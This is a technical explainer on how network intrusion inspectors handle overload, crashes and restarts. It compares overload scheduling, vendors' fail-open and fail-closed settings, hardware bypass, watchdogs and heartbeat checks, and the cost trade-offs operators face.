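TCP packets should stay in order, so the scheduler for reassembly ranks whole connections. It ranks each one by the total processing time of its waiting packets divided by their total size. An earlier design used only the first waiting packet, so one slow packet could delay a legitimate connection indefinitely.

The scheduler must also choose which packet to discard when the queue is full. Most schedulers discard the newest, which nearly cancels the benefit, because an attacker can fill the queue with slow packets and keep everyone else's out. In a separate test with about 10 gigabits per second of innocent traffic and 3 of attack traffic, a scheduler that discarded the newest packet let through 0.38 gigabits per second, the same as serving packets in order of arrival. SurgeProtector instead discards the packet that takes the most processing time per bit, and it let through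 9.86.

### When the costs are only estimates

The scheduler needs to know how long a packet will take to process before processing it, which is rarely possible, so SurgeProtector estimates the time. For reassembly, it uses the length of the list it may have to search. This is an upper bound, because a search never goes past the end of the list. For rule matching, it adds up the slowest time per bit it has recorded for each rule the packet might match, then multiplies the total by the packet's size. In simulations of stream reassembly, using estimates instead of true times raised the displacement factor by at most 0.05, even when the attacker knew both. Rule matching gave similar results.

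Cost estimates don't have to be accurate if they put packets in the right order. *Robust Heuristics* (Chiang, Atre and Sadok, 2022) proves that the limit of 1 still holds as long as packets with a higher true cost per bit get higher estimates. An IDS that estimates every cost at twice its true value would therefore keep the same limit. If the estimates only sort packets into the right size classes, and the costs in each class differ by at most a factor of *k*, the limit rises to *k*.

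Estimates that put packets in the wrong order can remove the limit. If the scheduler expected the 800-microsecond packet in the example to take 0.4 microseconds, it would calculate 0.0005 microseconds per bit and serve that packet before the innocent ones, and the displacement factor would return to 1,000. An attacker might also influence the estimates for rule matching, because they depend on past traffic. A few very slow packets could raise the estimate for a rule and delay innocent packets that might match it.

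Chiang and colleagues show that interrupting packets that run over their estimate isn't enough protection on its own. Their example is a scheduler that pauses such a packet, doubles its estimate and puts it back in the queue. An attacker can make the IDS do most of the work on innocent packets and then never finish them. If innocent traffic uses a share *ρ* of capacity, the displacement factor can reach at least *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), which is 1 at half load, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

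### An attack in a packet that is never inspected

The displacement factor measures how much innocent traffic gets through, not how many attacks the inspector detects. When there is enough capacity, SurgeProtector eventually serves every packet, but during an overload it discards the packets that take the longest to process per bit. An attacker who knows this can hide an attack in one of those packets.

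In Pigasus, the rule matcher tells the hardware whether to forward or drop each packet, so an attack in a packet that it never processes should not reach its target. An innocent user whose packets are slow to inspect gets the same treatment, and Atre and colleagues say that their scheduler doesn't guarantee fairness. (The next section discusses when to stop traffic that nobody has inspected.)

In a passive IDS, the original packet has already arrived by the time the scheduler discards the copy. Suppose 62,500 innocent packets per second keep the IDS in the example half busy. An attacker adds 1,250 decoys per second, each 800 bits long and taking 800 microseconds to process. The decoys add only 1 megabit per second of traffic but need a full second of processing every second. The IDS inspects every innocent packet, so the displacement factor is zero, and it uses the remaining half second to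 inspect half of the decoys. But if the attacker puts the real attack in a packet that needs slightly more time per bit than the decoys, the IDS won't reach it while the decoys keep coming.

The scheduler keeps innocent traffic moving, as intended, but it makes a passive IDS more likely to miss an attack if the attacker can make the attack itself slow to inspect. That isn't always possible, since the attack still has to work on its target. But a passive IDS that gives priority to packets it can inspect quickly should at least record the ones it skips.

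### Recording what the inspector missed

Paxson's fallback, the watchdog timer and backup recorder described earlier, covers a monitor that has stopped altogether. According to *Crash attacks*, the watchdog checks only every *T* seconds, so a packet that gets stuck just after one check can go unnoticed for almost 2*T* seconds. Before stopping Bro, the watchdog saves a copy of Bro's memory to help a programmer find the cause. The backup program then records only the traffic that passes Bro's filter.

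The watchdog doesn't trigger when the monitor is slow but still making progress. In Crosby and Wallach's attack, each colliding packet took about 42 milliseconds to process, so Bro could lose most of its traffic without spending several seconds on any one packet.

Recording all the time avoids this problem, but a link that carries 10 gigabits per second fills 108 terabytes of storage a day. Storing only the first part of each connection, as the Time Machine system does, reduces the amount and is useful for investigating past incidents. But if the IDS also inspects only the start of each connection, an attack later in the connection will be missing from both the alerts and the recording. The recorder should therefore give priority to traffic the IDS skipped.

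*Tolerating Overload Attacks Against Packet Capturing Systems* (Papadogiannakis, Polychronakis and Markatos, 2012) describes a modified version of libpcap, the library Snort uses to capture packets. During an overload, the library moves selected packets to disk, and Snort processes them later. It chooses the packets partly at random so that an attacker can't predict the choice. The paper reports that this made Snort resistant to bursts of traffic and to inputs that are slow to inspect.

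Storing excess packets for later delays their inspection. In the queue example, 1.2 million packets arrive per second and the IDS inspects 1.0 million. If that overload lasts ten minutes, the IDS has to store 120 million packets, or about 109 gigabytes. If traffic then falls to 800,000 packets per second, the IDS needs another ten minutes to catch up using its spare capacity. An attacker who can keep the overload going for days may fill the disk before the IDS can catch up.

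An alert that arrives ten minutes late may still help the operator limit the damage, and a recording shows what the attacker did, but neither stops an attack that succeeds within seconds. Paxson suggested that if the disk fills up, a monitor could give up its archive and keep raising alerts.

### Charging more as the load rises

Another way to deal with overload is to make it expensive for the attacker. Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Bankrupting DoS Attackers*, analyse a server that charges a fee for each request. The client can pay by solving a computational puzzle, sending extra data or passing a test that is easy only for people. (The idea is older than the 2026 preprint, since Chakraborty and colleagues posted a first version in 2022.)

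The first request in each round costs 1, the second 2, and so on. A round ends when the server estimates that at least one honest request has arrived, and the price then goes back to 1. If an attacker sends 100 requests in a round before one honest request arrives, the attacker pays 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 and the honest client pays 101. Processing each request costs the server 1, so the server and the honest client together spend 202. If the attacker sends 200 requests instead, the attacker pays 20,100, about four times as much, while the server and the honest client together spend 402, about twice as much.

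In general, if the server's estimates of honest traffic are accurate to within a constant factor, the amount the honest side spends grows roughly with the square root of what the attacker spends. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no pricing method can do fundamentally better under these conditions. The server only has to estimate how many honest requests have arrived, which it can often do from the normal rate, and doesn't have to identify which requests are honest. The algorithm doesn't need to be secret, because the proof assumes that the attacker knows all of it.

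The price may rise while a payment is on its way to the server, forcing the client to try again. A second version of the method therefore changes the price only in powers of two, which reduces the number of retries. When delays are limited, this version has nearly the same cost as the original.

An IDS can't use this method as it stands. The analysis assumes that every request takes the server the same amount of work, but one packet can take an IDS over a million times as long as another. A passive IDS also can't charge senders or refuse packets that arrive without payment. An inline inspector could refuse them, but ordinary programs aren't built to pay. The evidence so far consists of proofs and preliminary simulations of a server and its clients, with no tests on a network inspector. A public service that controls its clients' software would be a more natural place to try the method.

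## Choosing whether uninspected traffic passes or stops

Many inline inspectors let the operator choose whether they fail open or fail closed, and the operator can choose differently for different failures. An inspector may be overloaded, crash, restart after an update, run out of memory, or receive traffic that it can't parse. An attacker can cause some of these failures far more easily than others.

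### Cisco's settings for a busy and a stopped inspector

Cisco's firewalls use Snort to inspect traffic. An operator can join two network ports into an inline set, so that packets entering one port leave through the other after inspection. According to Cisco's *Configure an Inline Set*, each set has a Snort Fail Open option, with separate switches for when Snort is busy and when it is down. Snort is busy when it can't process traffic fast enough because its buffers are full or another software resource is running short, and it is down when it is restarting. By default, the firewall drops traffic when Snort is busy and passes it uninspected when Snort is down.

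With these defaults, an attacker can cause an outage by overloading Snort, or get traffic through uninspected by stopping it. Cisco documents no separate setting for crashes, so the Down setting appears to cover them as well as planned restarts.

While the firewall fails open, it still applies access rules based on simple features such as addresses and port numbers, but it does not perform application control or deep inspection. It would therefore block a connection to a forbidden port but pass the phf request to a public web server.

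Failing open doesn't prevent every interruption. Some packets can wait in a buffer for several seconds before the firewall detects that Snort is down, according to Cisco's *Snort restart traffic behavior*. The firewall component that hands packets to Snort also can't distinguish between Snort being slow and being stuck, because it only monitors how smoothly Snort is emptying the queue. When the queue is full, the component drops packets and counts them as busy drops. If Snort gets stuck, a firewall with the default settings may therefore drop traffic at first and pass it later.

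A single packet that is slow to inspect can also briefly interrupt inspection if the system restarts to limit the delay. Cisco's Automatic Application Bypass partly restarts Snort when one packet takes too long to process. During the partial restart, a few packets pass uninspected or are dropped, depending on the settings, according to Cisco's *Configurations that Restart the Snort Process When Deployed or Activated*.

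Different rules apply when the firewall routes traffic between networks instead of using an inline set. By default, it lets an open TCP or UDP connection pass uninspected if at least one of the connection's packets arrives while Snort is down. It drops new connections and all other protocols, as well as some traffic on open connections, such as decrypted TLS. An operator can turn off this preservation of open connections, so that the firewall drops everything.

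The default lets existing connections continue and blocks new ones during the failure, so an attacker who connected beforehand stays connected. After restarting, Snort inspects only new connections, because it may have missed the start of the old ones. Even if the restart takes only ten seconds, an old connection that stays open for another eight hours goes uninspected the whole time.

Operators can run `show inline-set` to check what an inline set will do. In an example from Cisco, the output lists fail-open as on for "snort down" and off for "snort busy".

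### What other makers do

Suricata's settings are divided by cause. Suricata's *Exception Policies* lists six conditions that can each have their own policy. Four are memory limits: for TCP sessions, for stream reassembly, for the table of connections, and for IP fragments. The other two are a connection that Suricata starts reading in the middle and an error in a parser, the code that interprets a protocol such as HTTP. The main choices are:

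| Policy | What happens to the traffic | What Suricata still does |
|---|---|---|
| `drop-flow` | This packet and the rest of the connection drop | Stops decoding and parsing the connection |
| `drop-packet` | This packet drops | Continues with later packets |
| `pass-flow` | The connection passes | Reassembles, parses and logs it, without looking for attacks |
| `bypass` | The connection passes | Nothing more |

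In inline mode, Suricata's default for most conditions is `drop-flow`, or `drop-packet` where it can't apply a policy to the whole connection. During a shortage, `bypass` saves more memory than `pass-flow`, which still reassembles the traffic but leaves a log for investigators.

After a restart, Suricata handles open connections differently from Cisco. It drops them by default, unless the operator has allowed it to pick up connections in the middle. Users have to reconnect, but Suricata then inspects the new connections from the start. The same policy can cause Suricata to drop a whole connection when the operator has chosen only `drop-packet` for a memory limit, because it may treat the connection's next packets as the middle of an unknown one.

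None of the six policies covers a processor that has fallen behind. They also can't apply after Suricata has crashed, because Suricata itself carries them out. Whatever passes packets to Suricata then determines what happens to the traffic, so the operator has to configure it separately.

Palo Alto Networks firewalls queue up to 64 TCP segments (the pieces of data that TCP sends) for content inspection. When the queue is full, the firewall by default forwards further segments uninspected, although Palo Alto Networks' *Device > Setup > Content-ID* recommends turning this off for maximum security. Sixty-four full-size segments carry about 93 kilobytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second download delivers in three quarters of a millisecond, so even a very short stall in inspection can let some data through uninspected. The counter `ctd_exceed_queue_limit` records how often this has happened.

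According to the manual, the reason to keep the default is that senders have to retransmit any segments the firewall drops, which can slow down or break some applications, especially on busy networks. *Forward segments exceeding TCP content inspection queue*, a forum post by an operator, describes such a case. After the operator turned off forwarding on a new pair of firewalls, nearly everything worked, but a few web downloads became very slow or stopped completely. The same download sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. This is only one report, but such an intermittent fault would be hard to trace to a security setting.

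The same firewall has a separate queue for identifying which application a connection belongs to, and its default is the opposite. The firewall does not forward segments that exceed the limit, which may delay some connections. It can also send suspicious content to Palo Alto Networks' cloud service for analysis. Administrators can set a maximum wait and choose whether to allow or block the content if no answer arrives in time. For analysis of possible malware, the default wait is 30 seconds. Administrators therefore also need a policy for a slow cloud service or internet link, even if the firewall has spare capacity.

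Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls have a switch that sets whether traffic passes or stops when the IPS buffer is full, and the default is to block it, according to Fortinet's *config ips global*. An older edition of that document describes the switch as applying when the IPS process crashes. Fortinet's *Configuring fail-open* explains that in a still older version, the switch applied when the engine failed "for any reason", and the default was to fail open. An operator shouldn't assume that one switch covers both overload and crashes, or that it means the same thing after an upgrade.

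A FortiGate firewall can drop traffic during an overload even when fail-open is on. *Technical Tip* (ppatel, 2020), a note by a Fortinet employee, warns that this happens when the firewall uses nTurbo hardware acceleration. It also advises against making the buffer too small, which may trigger fail-open mode too early, or too large, which uses memory and may push the firewall into "conserve mode", its response to a memory shortage.

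FortiGate firewalls enter conserve mode at 88% memory use and drop new sessions at 95%, according to the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) in *The FortiGate firewall must fail to a secure state* (2025). DISA, which writes configuration rules for the Defense Department, requires operators to turn off fail-open for both the IPS and the antivirus scanner.

Suricata's default has also changed from failing open to failing closed. An edition of Suricata's *Exception Policies* for version 6 says that Suricata ignored these conditions by default, but version 7.0 would drop the affected traffic in inline mode. Vendors do not all agree, though. Forcepoint, another firewall maker, still allows traffic by default if Snort inspection fails, according to its *Add Access rules for Snort inspection*.

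### The case for failing open

The argument for failing open is that it does harm less often than failing closed. An inspector that fails closed interrupts the service every time it fails, whereas one that fails open does harm only if an attack it could have stopped arrives before inspection resumes.

Suppose an inspector is down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, and the site receives ten serious attacks a year. If failures and attacks are independent, the expected number of attacks during a failure is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 per year, or one every thousand years. Failing closed would prevent that attack but would also interrupt service for about 53 minutes every year.

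Failing open looks far cheaper if an outage costs $1,000 per minute and a successful attack costs $1 million. Failing closed would then cost about $53,000 a year, while failing open would cost 0.001 × $1 million, or $1,000, even if every uninspected attack succeeded.

The calculation multiplies the number of attacks by the share of time that the inspector is down. This is correct only if an attack is no more likely to arrive during a failure than at any other time. Otherwise, the calculation should use the probability that the inspector is down when an attack arrives, and an attacker who can make the inspector fail controls that probability. If attackers can cause the failure in half of the ten attacks each year, five go uninspected. This is 5,000 times as many as before, although the inspector may be down for hardly any longer over the year.

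At $1 million each, the five attacks would cost $5 million. In this example, the two policies cost the same when attackers can cause a failure in about 0.5% of attacks, or one in 190. The case for failing open therefore depends much more on whether an attacker can cause a failure than on how often the inspector fails by accident. An uptime record isn't enough to determine whether an attacker can do this, because it mostly covers periods when nobody was trying to make the inspector fail.

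### Failures that an attacker can cause

Cisco's recent security advisories show that attackers can cause some failures of this kind of inspector. In March 2026, Cisco (2026) disclosed five flaws that could let a remote attacker, without logging in, make Snort 3 restart and interrupt inspection. Another advisory that day described a similar flaw in firewalls with an SSL decryption policy (Cisco, 2026). Two months earlier, Cisco had disclosed a flaw that an attacker could trigger by sending many DCERPC requests.

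Cisco has fixed all seven flaws and knew of no malicious use when it published the advisories. It found three of them while working on customers' support cases, so ordinary traffic may already have been making Snort restart, though Cisco doesn't say so. The advisories don't show how often attackers can cause a failure in practice, and the example's figure of one half is an assumption. But they do show that the probability can't be assumed to be 0.01% just because that is the inspector's usual downtime.

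Six of the seven flaws require the attacker to send packets through an established connection. On a routed interface with Cisco's default setting, unless one of the exceptions applies, that connection could pass uninspected during the restart, and Snort wouldn't inspect it afterwards either. The advisories don't discuss this combination. After an unexpected restart, an operator can reduce the risk by closing connections that were open at the time, so that users reconnect and Snort inspects the new connections.

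The attacks on Bro and Snort described earlier show that overload is at least as easy to cause as a crash. An attacker can also fill an inspector's memory, or send malformed data that its parser can't read. The operator, however, chooses when a planned restart happens, so it is reasonable to assume that its timing is independent of attacks, unless the operator always installs updates at the same hour.

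It isn't always obvious which changes will restart the inspector. On Cisco's firewalls, installing a new version of Snort causes a restart, as does adding or removing an SSL policy. An update to the detection rules causes one only if it contains new or modified "shared object" rules, which Cisco supplies as compiled code. But updates are cumulative, so an update with no such rules of its own can still cause a restart if the operator skipped an earlier one that had them. Even a deployment that doesn't restart Snort can drop a few packets, according to Cisco's *Snort Restart Scenarios*. On routed interfaces, this may happen when the total processor load is above 60%, so it is better to deploy changes when traffic is light.

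### How failing closed can become an attack

An inspector that fails closed drops whatever it can't inspect, so anyone who can disable it can cut off the service. If an inline inspector that failed closed had the flaw Smith and colleagues found in Snort, an attacker sending only 4 kilobits per second of packets could have disrupted a whole site.

Deliberate failures also change the cost example. If attackers cause five failures a year and each leads to a ten-minute outage, failing closed costs another $50,000, far less than the $5 million cost of five successful attacks. But an attacker who wants an outage can keep going. At $1,000 per minute, a full day costs $1.44 million, so an outage of about three and a half days costs as much as the five attacks. If a site's likely attackers want to interrupt its service, failing closed may help them do it.

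The same objection applies to inspectors that block addresses automatically. Ptacek and Newsham warned in 1998 that an attacker can forge addresses to make such an inspector block traffic the organisation needs. Many attacks don't require the sender to receive a reply, so they can be sent from a forged address. An attacker can also fake attacks that normally need a TCP connection if the inspector doesn't check that the two machines completed the opening exchange.

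The damage a forged attack can do depends on how the system responds. If the system only closes the connection that seems to carry an attack, a forgery can break that connection but usually can't isolate the site. A system that changes a router's filters can block every packet from an address, which makes it more useful against a real attacker but more dangerous when deceived. A router also has room for only a limited number of filters, so an attacker can forge enough attacks to fill it, leaving no room to block the address that the real attack comes from. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some attacks may never justify an automatic response, because anyone can forge them without seeing a reply.

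Failing closed can also lead an operator to give up the protection. In its troubleshooting advice for an IPS that keeps crashing, Fortinet treats fail-open as a temporary measure until a fix is available. This is reasonable when a bug is interrupting a business, but an attacker who can repeat the crash may be able to wait for the operator to make the change. Deciding beforehand who may switch the inspector to fail-open, and for how long, would help.

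### Limiting what the failure affects

An operator can set a firewall to fail closed for only some traffic. Snort Fail Open is configured separately for each inline set, so the link to a public website can have one setting and the link to a customer database another. It is safer to divide traffic by which machines it can reach than by how busy each service is. Uninspected traffic should reach only machines that can withstand it for a while. Those machines need current security updates, and they shouldn't have an uninspected route to the database.

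Another option is to isolate the source of the overload. This works best when the failure is confined to one connection. Suricata, for example, can drop a connection that its parser can't read without affecting the others. The attacker then gains nothing by causing the error, except perhaps by leading the operator to relax the policy.

Memory limits are harder, because the packet that reaches the limit may not come from whoever used up the memory. Suppose an attacker fills the table with idle connections. The next customer who connects needs a new entry, but there is no room, so the inspector drops the customer's packet and keeps the attacker's entries. The inspector has to limit how many entries each sender can hold, or remove idle ones, before it starts dropping new arrivals.

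Per-sender limits bring back the problem of forged addresses. Counting only senders that have completed a TCP handshake makes forgery much harder, and exempting essential addresses prevents some of the worst mistakes. Neither measure stops an attacker who controls thousands of real machines. SurgeProtector, the scheduler described earlier, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on identifying who sent a packet.

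A standby inspector can take over when the main one fails. If two inspectors are each down 0.01% of the time and fail independently, both are down for only about a third of a second per year. But assuming independence repeats the mistake in the argument for failing open. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they are down together for over five minutes a year, a thousand times as long. And if they run the same software, a packet that crashes one can crash the other when the sender retransmits it.

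Operators can also disable an inspector and its standby at the same time by accident. Activating or deactivating an application detector (a component that recognises one application's traffic) restarts Snort on every managed device in the same administrative domain, according to Cisco's *Actions that immediately restart the snort process*. If the standby is in that domain, it restarts along with the main inspector. Putting the two in separate domains and updating them at different times would avoid this. A standby from a different maker is also less likely to share a flaw with the main inspector, but operators then have to maintain two sets of rules.

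A smaller version of the same idea is to divide the work inside one device. On two of its larger firewalls, Cisco runs two instances of Snort so the failure of one has little effect on traffic, according to Cisco's *Snort 3 multi-process support*. This limits the effect of an accidental crash better than that of a deliberate one, because an attacker may be able to reach both instances by opening several connections.

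None of these software settings helps if the whole device loses power. Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* explains that a software failure that triggers Snort Fail Open doesn't trigger the hardware bypass.

### A policy for each failure

The table below applies these arguments to two kinds of system. An outage usually does more harm than an intrusion for systems such as a public information service whose servers are well separated from everything else, while the reverse is usually true for systems such as a database of customer records. Most sites have both kinds and can give each its own policy. The entries are judgements, since no one has measured how often attackers cause each failure. Some products lack the settings needed to carry out the policies in the table.

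| Failure | Can an attacker cause it? | If an outage does more harm | If an intrusion does more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too busy | Yes, with a flood or with packets that are slow to inspect | Limit the sources that use the most processing time, then pass the excess and record it | Limit the same sources, then drop the excess |
| Crashed | Yes, if the software has an unpatched flaw | Switch to a standby, and pass traffic with an alarm if the standby fails too | Switch to a standby, drop traffic if it fails too, and close old connections after the restart |
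| Restarting after an update | Rarely, because the operator chooses the time | Pass traffic during the restart | Move traffic to a standby first, or drop it at a quiet hour |
| Out of memory | Yes, with many connections or fragments | Remove idle entries, then pass new connections uninspected and record them | Remove idle entries, then drop new connections |
| Unable to parse | Yes, but usually only on the attacker's own connection | Drop that connection, with exceptions for legitimate programs that cause errors | Drop that connection |

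## Keeping the link up with hardware bypass

An inline inspector that loses power can't run software, including the software that would let traffic pass when inspection fails. Many inspectors therefore have a hardware bypass, a circuit that directly joins the device's two network ports when power fails. The link stays up, but packets cross the device uninspected.

### Two ports, a switch and a timer

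In normal operation, a packet enters one port, goes through the inspection software and leaves by the other port. The bypass adds a switch that can connect the two ports directly instead. Gigamon's *Capabilities of Inline Bypass Solutions* lists optical switches and electrical relays for this job. When the module has no power, the switch always connects the ports, according to Gigamon's *Inline Networks*, so the bypass needs neither software nor a battery.

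A device can also stop working while it still has power, so the bypass has a watchdog timer that counts down on its own circuit and that software has to keep resetting. If the resets stop, the timer reaches zero and the switch joins the ports. On the network card in Silicom's *PE310G2BPI71 Bypass Adapter* (2020), the timer can be set to 0.1 × 2ⁿ seconds, where *n* is a whole number from 0 to 15. At the shortest setting, a tenth of a second, a busy but healthy machine might not reset the timer soon enough. A hung machine could block the link for almost 55 minutes at the longest setting.

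By default, the Silicom card starts up in bypass and stays there until software switches it to normal operation, so traffic crosses uninspected while the machine boots. The card also has a disconnect mode, which imitates an unplugged cable. Operators who prefer to fail closed can use this mode so that neighbouring routers can detect the dead link and look for another route.

Fibre links also have a length limit. During bypass, light has to travel through the cables on both sides of the card with nothing amplifying it in between. This is presumably why Silicom allows only 5 kilometres on single-mode fibre, half the usual distance. A longer link could work normally until the card first switches to bypass, and then fail.

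### How long the interruption lasts

The switch itself takes milliseconds, not counting software delays, according to *How long does a Network Module (netmod) take to go to Hardware*, by Rajib, a Cisco employee. The times are for Sourcefire appliances, a line of inspectors that Cisco took over.

| Link | Typical switching time | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.2 ms | 3 ms |
| Single-mode fibre | 4 ms | 10 ms |
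| Multimode fibre | 5 ms | 10 ms |

Users wait far longer for the connection to return. A customer who replied to Rajib had turned off a Sourcefire 8130 in a lab and lost the connection for eight seconds. About 15 minutes after turning it back on, the customer lost the connection for another eight seconds. Cisco's *Hardware bypass switchover* also warns that traffic is interrupted for several seconds when bypass turns on and again when it turns off. The devices at either end may have to agree on a link speed again, switches may check the network for loops, and routers may recalculate their routes. Cisco recommends turning on PortFast, a setting that shortens the switches' delay.

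The customer's appliance also had link state propagation turned on, a feature that takes one port down when the other goes down. Cisco's *Guidelines and Limitations for Interfaces*, written for a later product, advises against combining this feature with hardware bypass, so the combination may have added to the eight seconds.

The interruption is longest when software hangs. Stormshield's *Managing Bypass on SNS Firewalls* (2025) gives about 100 milliseconds for the switch, 3 to 10 seconds for neighbouring devices to detect the change, and a watchdog time of 1 to 4 minutes. After a hang, these add up to between 63 and 250 seconds. A power cut should interrupt traffic for only 3 to 10 seconds, because the watchdog isn't involved. Operators also have to turn the bypass on, because it is off by default, even during a critical failure.

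### A card inside the device or a switch outside it

An external bypass switch is a separate device with its own power supply. The network cables plug into it, and two more cables connect it to the inspector. The switch sends a test packet, called a heartbeat, into one side of the inspector and checks that it comes out the other. The default profile in Gigamon's *About Heartbeat Profiles* sends a heartbeat every second, allows 500 milliseconds for it to return, and treats the inspector as failed after three consecutive misses. With these settings, the switch detects a complete stop in about three seconds, compared with at least a minute for Stormshield's watchdog.

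The test covers the path that ordinary packets take, whereas a watchdog only checks that some software can reset a timer. The external switch also lets an operator unplug the inspector for repairs without cutting the link. However, it costs more and can also fail, so it needs its own physical bypass for power cuts.

Some external switches keep part of the protection during bypass. The Net Optics bypass switch, for example, can send the inspector a copy of the traffic, so an inspector that is still running can monitor it passively.

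A new installation may inspect no traffic. On Gigamon's protected links, a physical bypass and a software-controlled bypass are both on by default, and the operator has to change both settings before any traffic reaches the inspector. These defaults avoid interrupting the network during installation, but if the operator forgets to change either one, the link will carry traffic without inspection.

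### Four failures

The table assumes that the operator has turned the bypass on and set it to pass traffic.

| Failure | Bypass card in the inspector | External bypass switch | What happens to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Acts immediately | Acts when its link to the inspector goes down | Stops for a few seconds, then passes uninspected |
| Operating system hang | Acts when the watchdog timer runs out | Acts after several missed test packets | Stops until the bypass acts, then passes uninspected |
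| Inspection process crash | Acts only if the timer depends on that process | Acts unless other software still forwards the test packets | Stops, unless a bypass or other software passes it uninspected |
| Inspection too slow | Usually doesn't act | Acts if enough test packets in a row are late or lost | Slows down and loses packets, or passes uninspected if a bypass acts |

Makers largely agree on the first two rows. For example, the bypass on one of Trend Micro's web security appliances turns on when the power fails or the kernel crashes.

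In the third row, hardware and software settings can leave a gap. Cisco's *Hardware Bypass Triggers* lists crashes and restarts of the whole firewall application, but not of Snort, the inspection process inside it. If only Snort fails, the hardware bypass doesn't activate, and the Snort Fail Open settings described earlier determine whether traffic passes or stops.

A home-built inspector may have no such settings. Before putting Snort inline on a machine with a bypass card, Daleux (2012) asked Snort's users how to keep traffic flowing if Snort crashed, in *don't interrupt traffic when snort inline crashes*. The card would forward traffic if the machine crashed. But if only Snort crashed, the card wouldn't act because the machine would still be up, and every packet would be lost. Nebrera (2012) replied that a separate program should watch the Snort process or its statistics, and switch the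 card to bypass if something was wrong.

Leaving Snort failures to software lets an operator choose to drop traffic when Snort crashes (fail closed). A hardware bypass that acted on those crashes would override that choice. But if the operator leaves the hardware bypass on, traffic still passes uninspected when the whole firewall crashes, so an attacker who can crash the firewall can get past it.

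### Why a healthy watchdog doesn't prove inspection

On Stormshield's firewalls, a component called the hardware manager resets the watchdog. This works well for detecting a hung operating system, because the hardware manager hangs too. But a separate process can keep resetting a watchdog after the inspection process has crashed, so the resets show only that the operating system still gives that separate process some processor time.

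A better arrangement makes the reset depend on inspection. ntop's *Hardware Bypass Support* describes nEdge, an inline program that uses Silicom cards. A card stays in bypass until nEdge starts forwarding traffic and returns to bypass if nEdge stops running or its main packet-handling path gets stuck.

Even resetting the timer after every packet would not prove that inspection was keeping up. As with Bro's own watchdog, a slow program that was still making progress would keep resetting the timer while it lost most of its traffic.

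Trend Micro's TippingPoint inspectors use a more thorough check, which monitors packet counters at each stage of inspection, the number of dropped packets, free memory, and whether packets are queuing unprocessed. The check works best with some minimum amount of traffic, because a stuck engine looks much like an idle one. When the device detects a failure, it stops inspecting and by default passes all traffic.

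According to Trend Micro, this fallback can also happen when traffic consistently exceeds the customer's licensed capacity. An attacker who can send that much traffic may be able to turn off inspection for everyone on the link. Operators can set the device to block traffic instead, but then the same flood can cause an outage.

### Test packets during an overload

Whether heartbeats reveal an overload depends partly on the size of the inspector's buffer. Suppose the inspector from the earlier queue example is inline behind a bypass switch with Gigamon's default settings. It receives 1.2 million packets per second, can inspect 1.0 million, and has a buffer that holds 2 million. After 2.5 seconds, 500,000 packets are waiting, so a heartbeat that joins the same queue takes 500 milliseconds to get through. Every later heartbeat takes longer and misses the deadline. The switch goes into bypass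 about six seconds after the overload began, before the inspector has lost any packets, because the buffer would take ten seconds to fill.

A buffer that holds only 200,000 packets gives nearly the opposite result. The longest wait is 200 milliseconds, so heartbeats come back in time unless the inspector drops them, and it drops one packet in six. If losses are independent, it takes an average of (6³ − 1) ÷ (5/6) = 258 seconds to lose three heartbeats in a row. On average, then, the bypass switch would treat the inspector as healthy for more than four minutes while connections lost a sixth of their packets.

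Once the switch is in bypass, the inspector receives no traffic and quickly clears its backlog. With the default settings, Gigamon's switch sends traffic through the inspector again after 30 seconds of successful heartbeats. If the attacker in the first example keeps the flood going, the link alternates between about six seconds of inspection and 30 seconds without any. The operator can prevent this by setting the switch to drop traffic or take the link down when the inspector fails.

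An ordinary heartbeat tests only whether the inspector forwards packets, so an inspector that has failed open still passes. Gigamon therefore also offers a negative heartbeat, a packet that a healthy inspector should block. If the packet comes back, the switch marks the inspector as failed.

A negative heartbeat should break a rule that only deep inspection can enforce. If it were aimed at a forbidden port, a Cisco firewall would still block it with Snort down, and the test would wrongly pass. Even such a packet can't, on its own, test stream reassembly or the many Snort rules that apply only to established connections.

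### A working link with no protection

The devices on either side of a bypassed inspector exchange packets as before, but with "no filtering" (Tran, 2012), so users have no reason to complain after the first few seconds. The help desk usually hears about a failure that drops traffic within minutes, but a bypass can last for weeks if nobody has set up an alarm.

A bypass may also outlast the fault that caused it. On Stormshield's firewalls, traffic stays uninspected until someone resets the bypass or the firewall restarts. If the operating system hangs at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody resets the bypass or restarts the firewall until 9 a.m. on Monday, traffic goes uninspected for 63 hours.

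The available signs are easy to miss:

- Stormshield's sample log entry for a bypass after a watchdog timeout has priority 6, which means "informational" on the usual logging scale. An alarm system that forwards only warnings and errors would ignore it.
- TippingPoint inspectors report an inspection throughput of 0.0 during fallback, which could pass for a quiet link.
- Gigamon can send a notification when a link's state changes, but the operator has to turn on that notification.

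A hung or unpowered inspector can't send an alarm itself. Another machine has to query it regularly and treat silence as a failure. It can also compare the inspector's throughput with the traffic on a neighbouring switch. If the switch carries 2 gigabits per second and the inspector reports none, something has bypassed it. Operators can also force a bypass by hand for maintenance, so the alarm should cover deliberate bypasses that someone has forgotten to end. (Cutting the power on purpose tests both the bypass and the alarm, as the next section discusses.)

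Ending the bypass interrupts users again. Stormshield's firewalls shut down connections that began during the bypass, so both sides have to reconnect under inspection.

### Two inspectors instead of a bypass

A second inspector can keep both the link and the inspection going when the first one fails. It costs more than a bypass, and some makers don't let customers combine the two in the same device. Stormshield's bypass is incompatible with its high-availability feature, which pairs two firewalls. Cisco's *Guidelines for configuring inline sets and passive interfaces* lists the same restriction. One likely reason is that a failed inspector in bypass would keep carrying traffic that should move to its partner.

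Hardware bypass can be combined with backup inspectors. An external switch from Net Optics can move traffic from a primary inspector to a backup. On Cisco's Firepower 9300, several inspection units can share one chassis, and the hardware bypass acts only when the last unit fails.

A standby protects well against a broken power supply or a failed disk, because such faults rarely affect both machines at once. It does little against overload. If 1.2 million packets per second overload the first inspector, they will also overload an identical standby. Two inspectors that share the traffic can be overloaded even without an attacker. If each runs at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other has to handle 120%. Each should stay below 50%, or below 75% in a group of four that has to survive one failure.

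One input can also stop both inspectors in turn, as in the earlier case of a retransmitted packet that crashes two machines running the same software. If the active inspector copies its connection table to the standby for a smooth takeover, an attacker who fills one table may fill both. These scenarios are inferred from how such pairs work, not drawn from published incidents, so their frequency is unknown.

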